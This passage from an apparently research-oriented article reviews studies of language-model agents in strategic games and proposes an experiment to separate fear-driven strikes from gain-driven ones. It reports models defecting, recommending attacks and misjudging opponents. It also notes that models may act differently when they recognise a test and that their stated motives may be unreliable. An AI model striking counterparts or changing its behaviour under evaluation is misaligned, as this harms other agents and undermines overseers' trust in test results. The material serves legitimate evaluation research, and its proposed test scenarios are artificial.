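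Models with correct beliefs about an opponent could still choose badly. In games where the opponent's strategy was hidden, a model would have earned more about 95 per cent of the time if it had played the best reply to its internal belief. Llama 3.1 70B achieved only about a third of the possible improvement over random play. The models also gave too little weight to new evidence as a game went on. An agent that does this might keep trusting a counterpart that had turned hostile, or keep fearing one that had shown itself to be peaceful.

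*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) reports related mistakes in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. A model playing against tit for tat, a strategy that copies its opponent's last move, misidentified the strategy in almost half the rounds. When it identified the strategy correctly, it learned to cooperate. It also leaned towards defection against other strategies it struggled to identify. Misjudging a counterpart can therefore make a model more aggressive than necessary.

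Neither experiment lets an agent disable its counterpart. Sobotka and colleagues also used opponents with fixed strategies in these games, so a model never faced an opponent that treated it as a threat.

### What such tests can show

These experiments show how a change in the setting affects a model better than they predict how often a deployed agent would attack. Wording alone can have a large effect. When Cobben and colleagues removed the stories from their prisoner's dilemmas and left only the payoffs, models defected, which is the equilibrium choice, about 91 per cent of the time. Adding numerical payoffs to the stories also made several models more selfish. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, also concludes that extra information in the prompt easily sways models in economic games. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) notes that Payne's simulations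 were all in English and raises the question of whether another language might strengthen restraint.

Wording may affect models' behaviour partly because they recognise textbook games. Their training data includes many discussions of the prisoner's dilemma, and in Chupilkin's games with a known end, models recited the standard argument for attacking at once. They might not apply that theory when they meet an unfamiliar agent on an unfamiliar server. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) reviews 15 studies that compare models with people, and finds models fairer, more cooperative or closer to equilibrium. In a prisoner's dilemma, cooperating more means moving away from equilibrium, so the overall pattern is weak evidence about restraint.

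Role-play also makes the results harder to interpret. Payne's prompts described one of the two leaders as unpredictable and fond of dramatic gestures, and Gemini then wrote about using its unpredictable reputation. Payne replies that every model played both leaders and kept its own style in each role. This is good evidence that the models differ, but it does not show how any of them would act without a role. Human role-play is no more reliable a guide, though in one tabletop exercise, players acting as misaligned AIs refused to build superintelligent successors because they doubted they could control them.

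Tests that pair a model with a copy of itself don't show how it acts with a different model. When Cobben and colleagues paired different models, the share of best outcomes fell by an average of 6 percentage points, and the loss fell mainly on the most cooperative models. But even copies do not always act alike. In Chupilkin's basic game, both agents attacked in 27 games and only one agent attacked in 25, which is almost exactly what independent choices would produce.

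None of these tests has real stakes, and a model that noticed this might behave differently. Cobben and colleagues found that only 0.34 per cent of the reasoning they sampled showed signs that a model had recognised a test and changed its behaviour. This low figure is reassuring only if models write down such suspicions. Sobotka and colleagues found that a model's statements about its opponent are often less accurate than what can be read from its internal activity, so its stated motive for attacking may be unreliable too.

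### An experiment that would hide the counterpart's aims

A direct test could use the payoff table from the opening section, with d = 10 and µ = 1. Each agent would know its own cost of striking and the range of costs its counterpart might have, but not the counterpart's actual cost. If every cost in the range is equally likely, the theory makes these predictions.

| The agent's cost | Counterpart's cost is at most 15 | Counterpart's cost is at most 9 | Counterpart cannot strike |
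|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Strike | Strike | Strike |
| 2 | Strike | Strike | Hold |
| 4 | Hold | Strike | Hold |

In the first two columns, both agents' costs come from the same range. The last column distinguishes attacks made out of fear from attacks made for gain, without relying on what a model writes. An agent that strikes a harmless counterpart wants the gain, while one that strikes only when its counterpart can strike back is acting from fear. The row for a cost of 4 tests whether a model can follow how fear spreads between agents, since changing one number in the prompt should turn restraint into attack. A model that only repeated a lesson about security dilemmas would probably give the same answer before and after the change.

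About 400 runs for each of the nine combinations would measure each strike rate to within 5 percentage points. The researchers should vary the story and the numbers, and pair different models as well as copies. In separate runs, they could ask each agent how likely it thinks a strike is, to see whether mistakes come from its beliefs or from how it acts on them. They could then add a noisy signal of the counterpart's cost to test whether the agents learn from it. To make the stakes less artificial, they could give both agents real tasks in an isolated computer system, where a strike would stop the other agent from finishing its work.
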